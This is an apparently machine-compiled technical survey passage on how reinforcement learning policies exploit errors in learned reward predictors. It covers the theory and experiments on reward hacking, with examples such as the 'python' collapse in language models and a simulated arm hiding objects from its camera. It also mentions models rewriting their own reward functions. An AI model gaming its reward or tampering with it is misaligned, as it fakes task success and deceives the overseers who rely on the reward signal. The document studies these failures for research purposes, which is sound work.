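# How reinforcement learning policies exploit errors in learned reward predictors

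## Reward predictors and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the program receives after each action. In a video game, the reward can be the score, but most tasks have no score. To train a robot to drape a cloth or put a book on a shelf, someone must first find a way to compute how well the robot is doing, which often means building a separate vision system or adding sensors. A common alternative is a reward predictor, also called a reward model. This second model, usually a neural network, learns from a limited set of human judgments to estimate the reward for behaviour that nobody has judged. The program then trains on these estimates. Some of them are too high, and training tends to steer the program toward the behaviour that earns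 them, whether or not that behaviour accomplishes the task.

A few standard terms are necessary. At each time step the environment is in a state *s*, for example the angles of a robot's joints or the pixels on a screen, and the learning program (the agent) takes an action *a*. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and an episode is one complete attempt at the task. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards,

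$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, J(π), is the return it earns on average, and training searches for a policy with a high value. The true reward *r* expresses what the designer wants. When a predictor supplies the reward, training maximizes the predicted reward *r̂* instead.

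Labels are scarce because reinforcement learning uses far more experience than people can watch. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games for 50 million steps each. An annotator compared pairs of 25-step clips, making at most 6,800 comparisons per run. These covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. At the team's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, that took about nine hours, and labeling all 50 million steps this way would take more than 1,300. Runs on physical robots are shorter, but the labeled share can be even smaller. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked a person for 25 to 75 labels per run, about 0.1% of the data the robot collected. For nearly all the unlabeled experience, the policy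 had only the predictor's estimate to learn from.

### Three kinds of predictor

The simplest design is regression. A person gives a trajectory a score *y*, the predictor adds up its own step-by-step rewards to get a predicted return, and training minimizes the squared difference between the two:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat G(\tau_i)-y_i\right)^2.$$

Treating coarse ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" as exact quantities is questionable. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, keep the squared error but apply it to ranks. Their method takes one trajectory from each rating class, sorts them by predicted return, and penalizes the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three trajectories have ratings 1, 2 and 0 and the predictor ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. *Multi-Task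 Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues instead for ordinary regression, on the ground that sorting ratings into classes discards the numerical value a rater may have intended.

A success classifier needs only yes-or-no labels. It outputs a probability *p* that a state shows the finished task, and for a label *y* of 1 (success) or 0 (failure) it minimizes the cross-entropy loss,

$$L=-\left[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\right].$$

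Singh and colleagues use log *p* as the reward, so a state with *p* = 0.01 receives about −4.6 and a state with *p* = 0.9 receives about −0.1. The probability often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, so the policy gets some reward for partial progress. Other teams apply a cutoff. In *PAKT* (2026), a system for robotic assembly tasks such as inserting a peg, the reward is 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, so a failed insertion that scores 0.86 receives the same reward as a perfect one.

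The third design learns from preferences. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one, and the predictor must assign rewards that explain the choice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For clips σ¹ and σ² it gives

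$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_{\sigma^1}\hat r}{\exp\sum_{\sigma^1}\hat r+\exp\sum_{\sigma^2}\hat r},$$

where the left side is the probability that the person prefers σ¹, and each sum runs over the steps of one clip. The loss is again the cross-entropy, this time between the predicted probability and the person's actual choice.

If the predicted rewards in clip A add up to 3 and those in clip B to 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88, that the annotator prefers A. The loss for that pair is 0.13 if the annotator chooses A and 2.13 if the annotator chooses B. After a choice of B, the next update pushes A's predicted reward down and B's up. Adding 10 to the predicted reward of every step leaves the probability at 0.88, because the clips are equally long and both sums rise by the same amount. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and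 Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. The zero point is arbitrary, and teams usually rescale the output before giving it to the policy.

The formula also makes assumptions about people. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is much better. A deeper problem is the assumption that people judge a clip by its total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) used 1,812 human preferences to compare this assumption with a model based on regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. On that dataset, the total-reward model had a loss of 0.62, only modestly better than the 0.69 from guessing, while the regret model had a loss of 0.57. A predictor can therefore learn a distorted reward even when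 annotators answer sincerely.

Researchers disagree about which kind of label is best. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons more easily than consistent scores, and that comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, where the size of the reward varies widely. On Atari games, neither had a consistent advantage. Kharyal and colleagues object that a comparison carries only one bit of information, and that an annotator shown two bad clips cannot say that both are bad. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because choosing among a few rating classes is much easier than giving an exact score.

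Some current systems combine these designs. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model on more than a million robot and human trajectories, using a loss that sums terms for preferences between trajectories, progress through the task and success. Progress is easy to label in an expert demonstration, where it rises from 0 to 1, but hard to define for a failed attempt that advances and then slips back. Comparing trajectories lets the model learn from those failures.

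### The training loop

Whatever the labels, the procedure is much the same:

1. Collect some behaviour, from an untrained policy, human demonstrations or a log of earlier runs, and label a small part of it.
2. Fit the predictor to the labeled set by minimizing one of the losses above.
3. Run the predictor over the unlabeled experience, so that every step has a predicted reward.
4. Train the policy to raise its predicted return.
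5. If the budget allows, label some of the new policy's behaviour, refit the predictor and return to step 3.

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, stopped after step 4. They had about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one version of the experiment, only 16 to 47 of these episodes, depending on the task, had a label for every time step. The predictor scored the recorded data, and the policy learned from that data alone. Ibarz and colleagues instead repeated the loop. They started with 500 comparisons, then ran 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, collecting fewer new comparisons per round as training proceeded.

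A frozen predictor finishes training before policy training begins, so if it overrates some behaviour, nothing in the process will correct it. A live predictor keeps receiving labels on the policy's current behaviour, so an annotator can mark down bad behaviour once it is common enough to appear in the clips. Christiano and colleagues tried both and reported poor results when all the labels came from the start of training, including a Pong policy that kept rallies going endlessly without scoring. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) concluded more generally that agents learn to exploit frozen models because the user cannot close the loopholes.

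Updating a predictor during training need not take many labels. Singh and colleagues ask a human to label the state with the highest predicted success since the last query, where a false positive would do the most damage. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, describes adding every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set as a failure, which needs no further human labels. This removes the incentive to linger in states that fool the classifier, although once the policy begins to succeed, some of the states labelled as failures will be real successes.

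A live predictor can also look better than it is. The policy and the predictor develop together, and the labels correct errors along the particular path that this policy took, so the policy's good final behaviour does not show that the predictor could train a new policy from scratch. The retraining test checks this. An experimenter freezes the finished predictor, trains a new policy on it from a random start, and measures that policy's true return. Ibarz and colleagues ran such a test as a small part of their Atari study, and in three of the nine games the new policy did much worse than the original. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made the test their main subject in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that a method whose reward fails the test has learned a policy and cannot accurately be said to have learned a reward function.

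The test requires knowing the true reward, so it is mostly practical in games and simulators. A low true return also does not establish exploitation by itself, because the new policy may have failed to learn. If the predicted return is high while the true return is low, the policy found something the predictor overrates, whereas if both are low, the problem is in the training.

### What counts as exploitation

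Exploitation is optimization that shifts a policy toward behaviour the predictor overrates. With both rewards on the same scale, let *e* = *r̂* − *r* be the predictor's error. Since returns are sums, the predicted value of a policy splits into two parts:

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)=J_{r}(\pi)+J_{e}(\pi).$$

Training raises the predicted reward, which is the true reward plus the predictor's error. It can do this by improving the behaviour or by moving to behaviour where the error is large and positive, and only the second is exploitation. A rise in predicted reward at the expense of true reward is usually called reward hacking.

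An error in a reward predictor does not by itself lead to exploitation. Konyushkova and colleagues found that their policies tolerated imperfect predictors quite well. Underrating also tends to be less harmful than overrating. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at controlled rates and found that false positives damaged learning far more than false negatives did. An agent that misses some of its deserved rewards can still learn from the rest, only more slowly, while a false positive rewards it for something other than the intended behavior.

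Definitions of reward hacking differ in how bad the result must be. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a very strict criterion, under which a proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite order. In one example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 point to 0), while the true reward ranks it below (1 point to 2). The paper proves that when all randomized policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Nearly every learned predictor is therefore hackable, and the definition can't be used to predict whether a given training run will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold.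 It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy to get a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, a policy can exploit several errors without counting as reward hacking, as long as its true reward doesn't fall below the base policy's.

Several other failures produce similar behaviour but need different remedies. One is a badly written hand-made reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of a traffic controller that maximizes average speed and may do so by having vehicles block the on-ramps to a highway. That mistake is in a formula that a person wrote and can read, whereas a learned predictor's mistake comes from how it generalized from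 its labels and may go unnoticed until a policy exploits it. Their method combines the two cases, because it repairs a hand-made reward by adding a correction learned from preferences, which is itself a reward predictor. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a further case, in which the scoring is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug in the simulator.

Annotators can also prefer the wrong behavior. In the Atari study, human annotators comparing clips of Pong preferred those in which the agent hit the ball to those in which it scored. A predictor that fits such labels perfectly will still reward the wrong behavior, and more labels of the same kind will only reinforce the error. Most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues therefore use a simulated annotator whose preferences follow the game score exactly. This rules out careless and misguided labels, so any remaining failure comes from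 either the predictor not fitting the data or the agent not maximizing the predicted reward.

Tampering means interfering with the machinery that produces the reward, such as the stored feedback, the predictor's code or the memory that holds the result. Leike and colleagues distinguish it from gaming, in which the machinery works as built but returns a wrong answer. Better labels can fix gaming, but preventing tampering requires secure software and hardware. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise, because a reward function could penalize tampering if the state recorded its effects. There is little evidence so far of tampering by trained systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward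 functions in under 1% of cases. The training conditions were artificial.

Finally, a policy can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the standard description of such an agent, which "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". During training, the intended goal and some other goal earn the same reward, and the difference appears only when the agent enters a new environment. Experimenters can distinguish goal misgeneralization from exploitation of a predictor by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function used in training. The score is low if that function is correct and high if it is an exploited predictor. Where the true reward is available, they can also train a second policy on it from the same starting point, as *CriticHack* (2026) does for a simulated robot opening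 drawers, and see whether the bad behaviour grows only under the predictor.

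## Why optimization finds the predictor's errors

### Two averages of the same error

A predictor can have a very small average error on the labeled set and still badly mislead a policy, because the policy is affected by errors in the states it visits, which may differ from the labeled ones.

To compare the two averages, it helps to write the return itself as an average. The occupancy measure of a policy π,

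$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi),$$

is the share of its time, discounted by γ, that the policy spends in state *s* taking action *a*. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the return carries the same factor, as in *Correlated Proxies*, then J(π) is the average reward over the states and actions the policy visits. The gap between predicted and true return is therefore

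$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a),$$

the average prediction error over those same states and actions. A test on held-out labels estimates something else, the average size of the error under the distribution *D* of the labeled set:

$$\varepsilon_D=\sum_{s,a}D(s,a)\,|e(s,a)|.$$

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a predictor is exact except on 1% of the labeled states, where it overestimates the reward by 1. Its average error is 0.01, which most teams would consider excellent. But if a policy reaches those states and stays there, the error is 1 at every step, so the policy's predicted return is close to the maximum while its true return is close to zero.

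Multiplying and dividing each term of the gap by *D* gives a bound that connects the two averages:

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_r(\pi)\right|\le C(\pi)\,\varepsilon_D,\qquad C(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{D(s,a)}.$$

The density ratio C(π) compares how often the policy visits a state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the labeled set, and takes the largest such ratio over all pairs. In the example, a policy that spreads its time evenly over the bad 1% has a ratio of 100. Multiplying that by the average error of 0.01 gives 1, which equals the error the policy collects. If the bad region makes up only 0.1% of the labels, the average error falls to 0.001, but the ratio rises to 1,000 and the product is still 1. If the region has no labels, the measured error is 0, the ratio is infinite, and the bound no longer limits the gap. The predictor may still be right in that region,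 but no result on the labeled set can show that it is.

A similar bound holds for squared error, which many predictors are trained to minimize. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gap is at most the root-mean-square error times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and *D*. In the example, the two factors are 0.1 and 10.

Researchers who study learning from recorded data call the density ratio a concentrability coefficient, and they disagree about how much coverage to require. According to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), most earlier analyses required a bounded ratio for every possible policy, but matching the best policy requires coverage only of the states and actions it visits. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this requirement substantially weaker, since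 covering every policy requires data on practically every state and action. Even the weaker requirement can fail, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the data alone cannot support consistent improvement when they never include some states that the best policy visits. Researchers also cannot compute the coefficient exactly, because it depends on the best policy, which is unknown.

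A policy that simply maximizes predicted reward needs data that cover more than the best behaviour, because training may lead the policy elsewhere. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a coefficient that accounts for this in problems with a single decision. The coefficient is the average of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability in the data of the least common action that some candidate predictor could rate highest. If the best action makes up half of the data, a coefficient based on that action alone is 2. If some candidate predictor could prefer an action that occurs once in 1,000 decisions, the paper's coefficient is 1,000, and if that action never occurs, it is infinite. One remedy is pessimism, which lowers the predicted reward wherever the estimate is uncertain. Liu and colleagues give the simple form $\hat r-\lambda s$, where *s* is an uncertainty score and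 λ sets the degree of caution. This works only if *s* is high where the predictor is wrong.

### Why the winning policy is overrated

Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest predicted return. Because π̂ wins on predicted return, its true return plus its error is at least as large as the same sum for π*. Rearranging gives

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le J_e(\hat\pi)-J_e(\pi^*).$$

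The left side is the regret, the true return lost by optimizing the predictor. It cannot be negative, so the predictor must overrate the policy it scores highest at least as much as it overrates the best policy. An error that adds the same amount to every policy's return cancels out and causes no regret. Underrating the best policy matters as much here as overrating a bad one, but most tasks have many nearly optimal policies, and the predictor would have to underrate all of them to cause as much regret.

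Selection favours overrated policies even when the predictor has no bias. If several policies have the same true return, and the predictor's error for each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the policy with the highest predicted return is overestimated on average by about 1.5 among 10 policies, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. Economists call this the winner's curse, after bidders who win an auction because they overestimated the prize. Similar policies tend to have similar errors, so a real search has fewer independent draws than policies, but a longer search still finds larger errors.

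According to *CriticHack*'s summary, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) found that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimization. The two inequalities above show when it does and when it doesn't. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share *d* of the labeled set, no density ratio exceeds 1/*d*, and the regret is at most 2ε_D/*d*. A low enough error therefore guarantees low regret, but the required error can be very small. With a million state-action pairs, *d* is at most one in a million, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 this way requires an average error below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

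No average error above zero, however small, is safe for every labeled set. For any such error, some labeled set has that share of its labels in a region where the predicted reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. A policy that can stay in that region may lose nearly all the achievable return. A team that reports only the average error therefore leaves out the label coverage needed to interpret it.

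### How optimization reweights behaviour

Training rarely goes all the way to the predictor's maximum. Many teams, particularly those that train language models, subtract a penalty for moving away from a starting policy π₀. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\hat r(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

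where *r̂*(τ) is the score of a whole attempt and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training could produce any distribution over attempts, the exact solution would be

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta},$$

with *Z* chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each attempt keeps its original probability, multiplied by the exponential of its score over β. The quantity 1/β measures how hard the policy optimizes, from 0 for no optimization upward.

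Differentiating this formula gives a simple rule. As 1/β increases, the logarithm of an outcome's probability changes at a rate equal to the outcome's mean score minus the current mean score of all attempts. Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its mean score exceeds the starting policy's average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this condition for language models that agree with users' false beliefs. They also give the exact change for any strength of optimization. If *g* is 1 for attempts that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest, its frequency changes by

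$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\;e^{\hat r/\beta}\right),$$

the covariance, under the starting policy, between the behaviour and the exponential weight. They prove a similar formula for drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, so the effect does not depend on reinforcement learning as such.

Suppose a policy's attempts succeed 20% of the time, fail in a misleading way 10% of the time and fail plainly 70% of the time. The predictor scores these outcomes 0.70, 0.75 and 0.10, so its one serious mistake is scoring misleading failures slightly higher than successes.

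| 1/β | Success | Misleading failure | Plain failure | Mean predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 38% | 21% | 40% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | 0.5% | 0.72 |
| 50 | 14% | 86% | 0% | 0.74 |

Success and the misleading failure both score above the starting average of about 0.29, so both become more common at first, while plain failure becomes rarer. Success peaks at about 57%, near 1/β = 6.8, where the mean predicted score reaches 0.70. Beyond that point, success scores below average and becomes less common, and past about 1/β = 42 it is rarer than before training. The mean predicted score rises throughout. At 1/β = 2 or 10, the policy is much better than before training, but the misleading failure has also become more common.

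If the misleading failure's score is lowered to 0.65, the predictor ranks all three outcomes correctly. Success then reaches 40% and the misleading failure 18% at 1/β = 2, and they reach 76% and 23% at 1/β = 10. Both still become more common because they score far above the plain failures they replace. A failure can therefore spread even when the predictor ranks success above every kind of failure.

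In this version, stronger optimization reduces misleading failures to 4% of attempts at 1/β = 50. But that depends on every misleading failure having the same score. Suppose instead that nine in ten of them score 0.633 and one in ten scores 0.80, which keeps the mean at 0.65. At 1/β = 50, misleading failures now make up 88% of attempts and successes 12%. Strong optimization favours whichever outcome has the highest scores, even if those scores are rare, so Shapira and colleagues warn that the direction of change can reverse as optimization increases.

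The formula describes an ideal optimum, but actual training also produces behaviour that the starting policy never showed. *CriticHack* therefore treats the formula as a first-order description, though it correctly predicted the direction of change in the paper's robot experiments.

### What a penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty limits exploitation. Anything with zero probability under the starting policy keeps zero probability, and if scores span a range *R*, no attempt becomes more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the labels also came from the starting policy, the density ratio is finite and the error bound applies. But with scores between 0 and 1, the cap on the ratio is about 7 when 1/β = 2 and about 22,000 when 1/β = 10, so the cap is informative only while optimization is weak.

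*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) makes a similar calculation. It bounds how poorly the policy that is optimal for the predictor covers the one that is optimal for the true reward, when both are under the same KL penalty. If the predictor is never wrong by more than 0.1, the bound is $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is about 7 for β = 0.1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.02. The bound depends on the size of the error relative to β, so a predictor that is safe under a strong penalty may be unsafe under a weaker one, even if its accuracy stays the same.

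The penalty also does not reverse the direction of change. In the table above, the misleading failure has the highest score, so it becomes more likely for every value of β. A stronger penalty reduces this increase, but it also limits the gains in success. Preventing the increase without giving up those gains requires changing the failure's score.

*Correlated Proxies* argues for penalizing the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, the same quantity as in the squared-error bound, instead of using the KL term that is usual for language models. The KL term compares action probabilities one step at a time, but in a physical or simulated environment a small change of action can lead to very different states. For example, a vehicle that steers slightly to the left at every step soon ends up on another road. The paper proves that maximizing the proxy minus the occupancy penalty gives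 a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In its experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and language models, penalties on occupancy gave higher true reward than penalties on actions, which were hard to tune in some of the environments. However, the guarantee requires setting the penalty's strength according to how well predicted and true reward correlate under the base policy. Users seldom know this correlation, and measuring it requires true rewards.

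### Which errors a policy can exploit

Some errors stay harmless through long training. A policy can exploit an error only if it produces the overrated behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. The error must also raise the predicted reward for that behaviour consistently. If the error occurs at random, no particular behaviour is reliably over-rewarded.

The best controlled evidence comes from language models trained with a checker that marks each answer right or wrong. Most of these checkers are programs or general-purpose language models, and few are predictors trained on a small labeled set, but a false positive affects the policy in the same way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate.

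*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case, an experiment that trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. It added false positives to a perfect checker, for example by making the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. With the perfect checker, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 85.6% correct. When the word "python" earned full reward, the model ended at 0.6%. It had learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning and levelled off at 64.3%. Nearly every answer then earned full reward, so the reward gave little signal for further improvement.

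Random errors did far less damage. When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the same model still reached 82.2%. Even among errors that the model could exploit, the initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. When the checker accepted answers within some distance above or below the correct one, training leveled off early. When it accepted only those on one side, it made strictly fewer errors but the results were worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

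Reachability, or how often the model already produces a behaviour, explains several of the differences. One instruction-tuned model never produced the word "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it. Egashira and colleagues also tested rewards for three-word phrases that the untrained model used at different rates. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of its outputs, and rewarding it drove the model to repeat the prompt and almost never solve the problem. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and when it was rewarded, the model stopped using it and answered 89% of problems correctly. Before training, answers containing either phrase were worse than average by about the same amount. Under the exponential formula, both phrases would become more common at first because both earn the maximum score. But training uses small batches of samples, and a behaviour that rarely appears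 in them can be displaced by correct answers that earn the same reward.

The team then tested planted words that were rewarded only some of the time. At 80%, "python" greatly delayed learning but no longer caused a complete collapse, and in the Qwen run performance fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models ignored the word and learned almost normally. The rule about average scores may explain this, since wrong answers containing the word then scored 0.5 on average, which is more than a beginner scores when it is right a fifth of the time but less than a model scores when it is usually right. Switching to the perfect checker on some training steps also reduces how often the error is rewarded. Doing so on one step in ten repaired most of the milder cases, but preventing the "python" collapse required one step in two.

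Policies also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that could be fooled by generic openings. A policy trained against it ended up producing just the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a third study, researchers added eight biases to judges. Policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never found the other two.

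### More capable policies reach more errors

If exploitation depends on which errors a policy can reach, a more capable policy should exploit more of them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on nine flawed, hand-written reward functions and measured the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the policy's neural network passed a certain size.

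One traffic task rewarded average speed when the true goal was a short commute. Policies with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed other cars slightly. Only policies with larger networks blocked the on-ramp, the exploit that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use as their example. In the pandemic task, the larger policy imposed restrictions well before infections became visible. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it did political damage that the flawed reward did not count. Both changes would have been hard to predict from the smaller policies' results.

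The experiments also varied capabilities other than network size. Longer training in Riverraid at first raised both the flawed reward and the true one, then lowered the true one. When the traffic policy could control acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the flawed reward stayed about the same. Giving the pandemic policy more test results had a similar but weaker effect. As a counterexample, larger networks played better and scored more points in a version of Riverraid that rewarded survival without shooting, because surviving longer also earned points.

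These results are only indirect evidence about learned predictors. Pan and colleagues' rewards were short formulas, each with one deliberate flaw, whereas a predictor trained on few labels may have many errors of different sizes, including some that even a weak policy could exploit. The later language model studies do include learned judges, and capability matters in them too. Gupta and Joshi report that policies too weak to produce a trigger cannot exploit it, and that on one set of logic problems shortcuts became more common with longer training and more reasoning. But models of similar size can behave differently. In one experiment, researchers first trained six models on examples that included a few instances of cheating. Two Qwen models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a Llama model of similar size cheated little or not at all.

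## Extrapolation into states nobody labeled

Where the labeled set has no examples, the density ratio is infinite and no bound applies. The predictor still outputs a reward for these states, and the policy trains on it as it would on an accurate one.

### What the labels leave open

Squared error, cross-entropy and the preference loss are averages over labeled examples. Two networks that agree on those examples have the same loss, even if one gives some unlabeled state a reward of 0 and the other gives it 5. Adjusting the weights to fit the labels also changes the outputs for unlabeled states. How they change depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the training algorithm. Penalizing large weights or adding distorted copies of the training images narrows the range of possible outputs, but neither supplies the true reward of an unlabeled state.

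For one common kind of network, theory predicts this side effect quite well. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit outputs 0 on one side of a threshold and follows a straight line on the other. As an input moves away from the data in a fixed direction, it eventually passes the last threshold in its path. From there on the same units stay active, so the network's output is also a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output settles toward this line quickly. For a two-layer ReLU network *f* and a direction *v*,

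$$f((t+h)v)-f(tv)\;\to\;\beta_v h\quad\text{as }t\to\infty,$$

and the remaining error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. The slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that trains on squared error in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines still explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range.

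Suppose a predictor estimates reward from how high a robot has lifted a block. The labels cover heights from 0 to 10 cm, where the true reward rises by 0.05 per centimetre. The true reward peaks at 1 at the target height of 20 cm and falls back to 0 at 40 cm, because a block that high has left the gripper. A line fitted to these labels gives the correct reward at 20 cm, but 2 at 40 cm and 3 at 60 cm. A held-out test on heights up to 10 cm shows no error, yet a policy that maximizes this predictor throws the block as high as it can. Inputs unrelated to the task can cause the same problem. If the labeled set contains only joint speeds between −1 and 1, a slope of 0.02 fitted to noise changes the predicted reward by at most 0.02 in that range, but adds 1 at a speed of 50.

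Extrapolation is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues also proved that the network recovers a linear target everywhere if there are enough data and they extend from the origin in every direction. In their tests, errors grew much larger when some inputs were always positive or when one input never changed. Labeled robot trajectories can easily have such gaps, for example if the object always lies on the same side of the arm.

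A success classifier converts its final sum into a probability, so its output cannot exceed 1, but it can still be confidently wrong. If the sum grows from 2 at the edge of the labeled data to 6 farther out, the probability rises from 0.88 to 0.998. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) credits Hein and colleagues with showing that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from the data because this sum keeps growing. The same paper reports measurements of a network built from GELUs, a smooth alternative to ReLUs. The network's output diverged on both sides of the data, even though a single GELU flattens out on one side.

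Predictors that take images as input may behave differently. Pixel values have fixed limits, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training images. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs differed more from the training data, the predictions moved toward a constant, which was often near the best guess possible without seeing the input. For squared error, that guess is the average label. Trained layers respond strongly to patterns common in the training data and weakly to others, so the signal from an unfamiliar image shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms determine the output.

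A reward predictor that gives unfamiliar images an average score is safer than one whose scores keep growing, but it can still mislead an untrained policy. If the labeled rewards average 0.4 and the policy earns 0.05 per step, blocking the camera could multiply its predicted reward by eight. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training targets so that the constant a network predicts for unfamiliar inputs corresponds to a cautious decision. For a reward predictor, that would mean including enough low-reward examples to keep the average low. They also found inputs for which networks don't predict this constant, including adversarial inputs, which are optimized to cause errors. A policy in training optimizes predicted reward, so it may well find exceptions that a sample of ordinary unfamiliar images would miss.

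### Three exploits in simulated control

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trained reward predictors on camera images for three simulated tasks. In the walker task, a two-legged figure earns reward for moving forward with its upper body raised. In the lifting task, a robot arm picks up a banana-shaped object from a tray that also holds three blocks, and in the stacking task it puts the red block on the blue one. Xu and Denil trained an expert policy on the simulator's true reward, saved trajectories from different stages of its training, from random movement to mastery, and used the same reward to label the states. They used 50 trajectories of 1,000 steps for walking, 50 of 400 steps for lifting, and 200 of 400 steps for stacking, which gave 50,000, 20,000 and 80,000 labeled states.

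A new policy then trained on the frozen predictor. The policy's experience was plentiful but unlabeled, which makes the setting semi-supervised. The policy received low-dimensional readings such as joint positions and velocities, while the predictor received only 64-by-64-pixel images.

In each task, the policy earned high predicted reward without doing what the designers intended. The walker held still in a pose that looked like walking. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the banana while its gripper was outside the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In the stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera.

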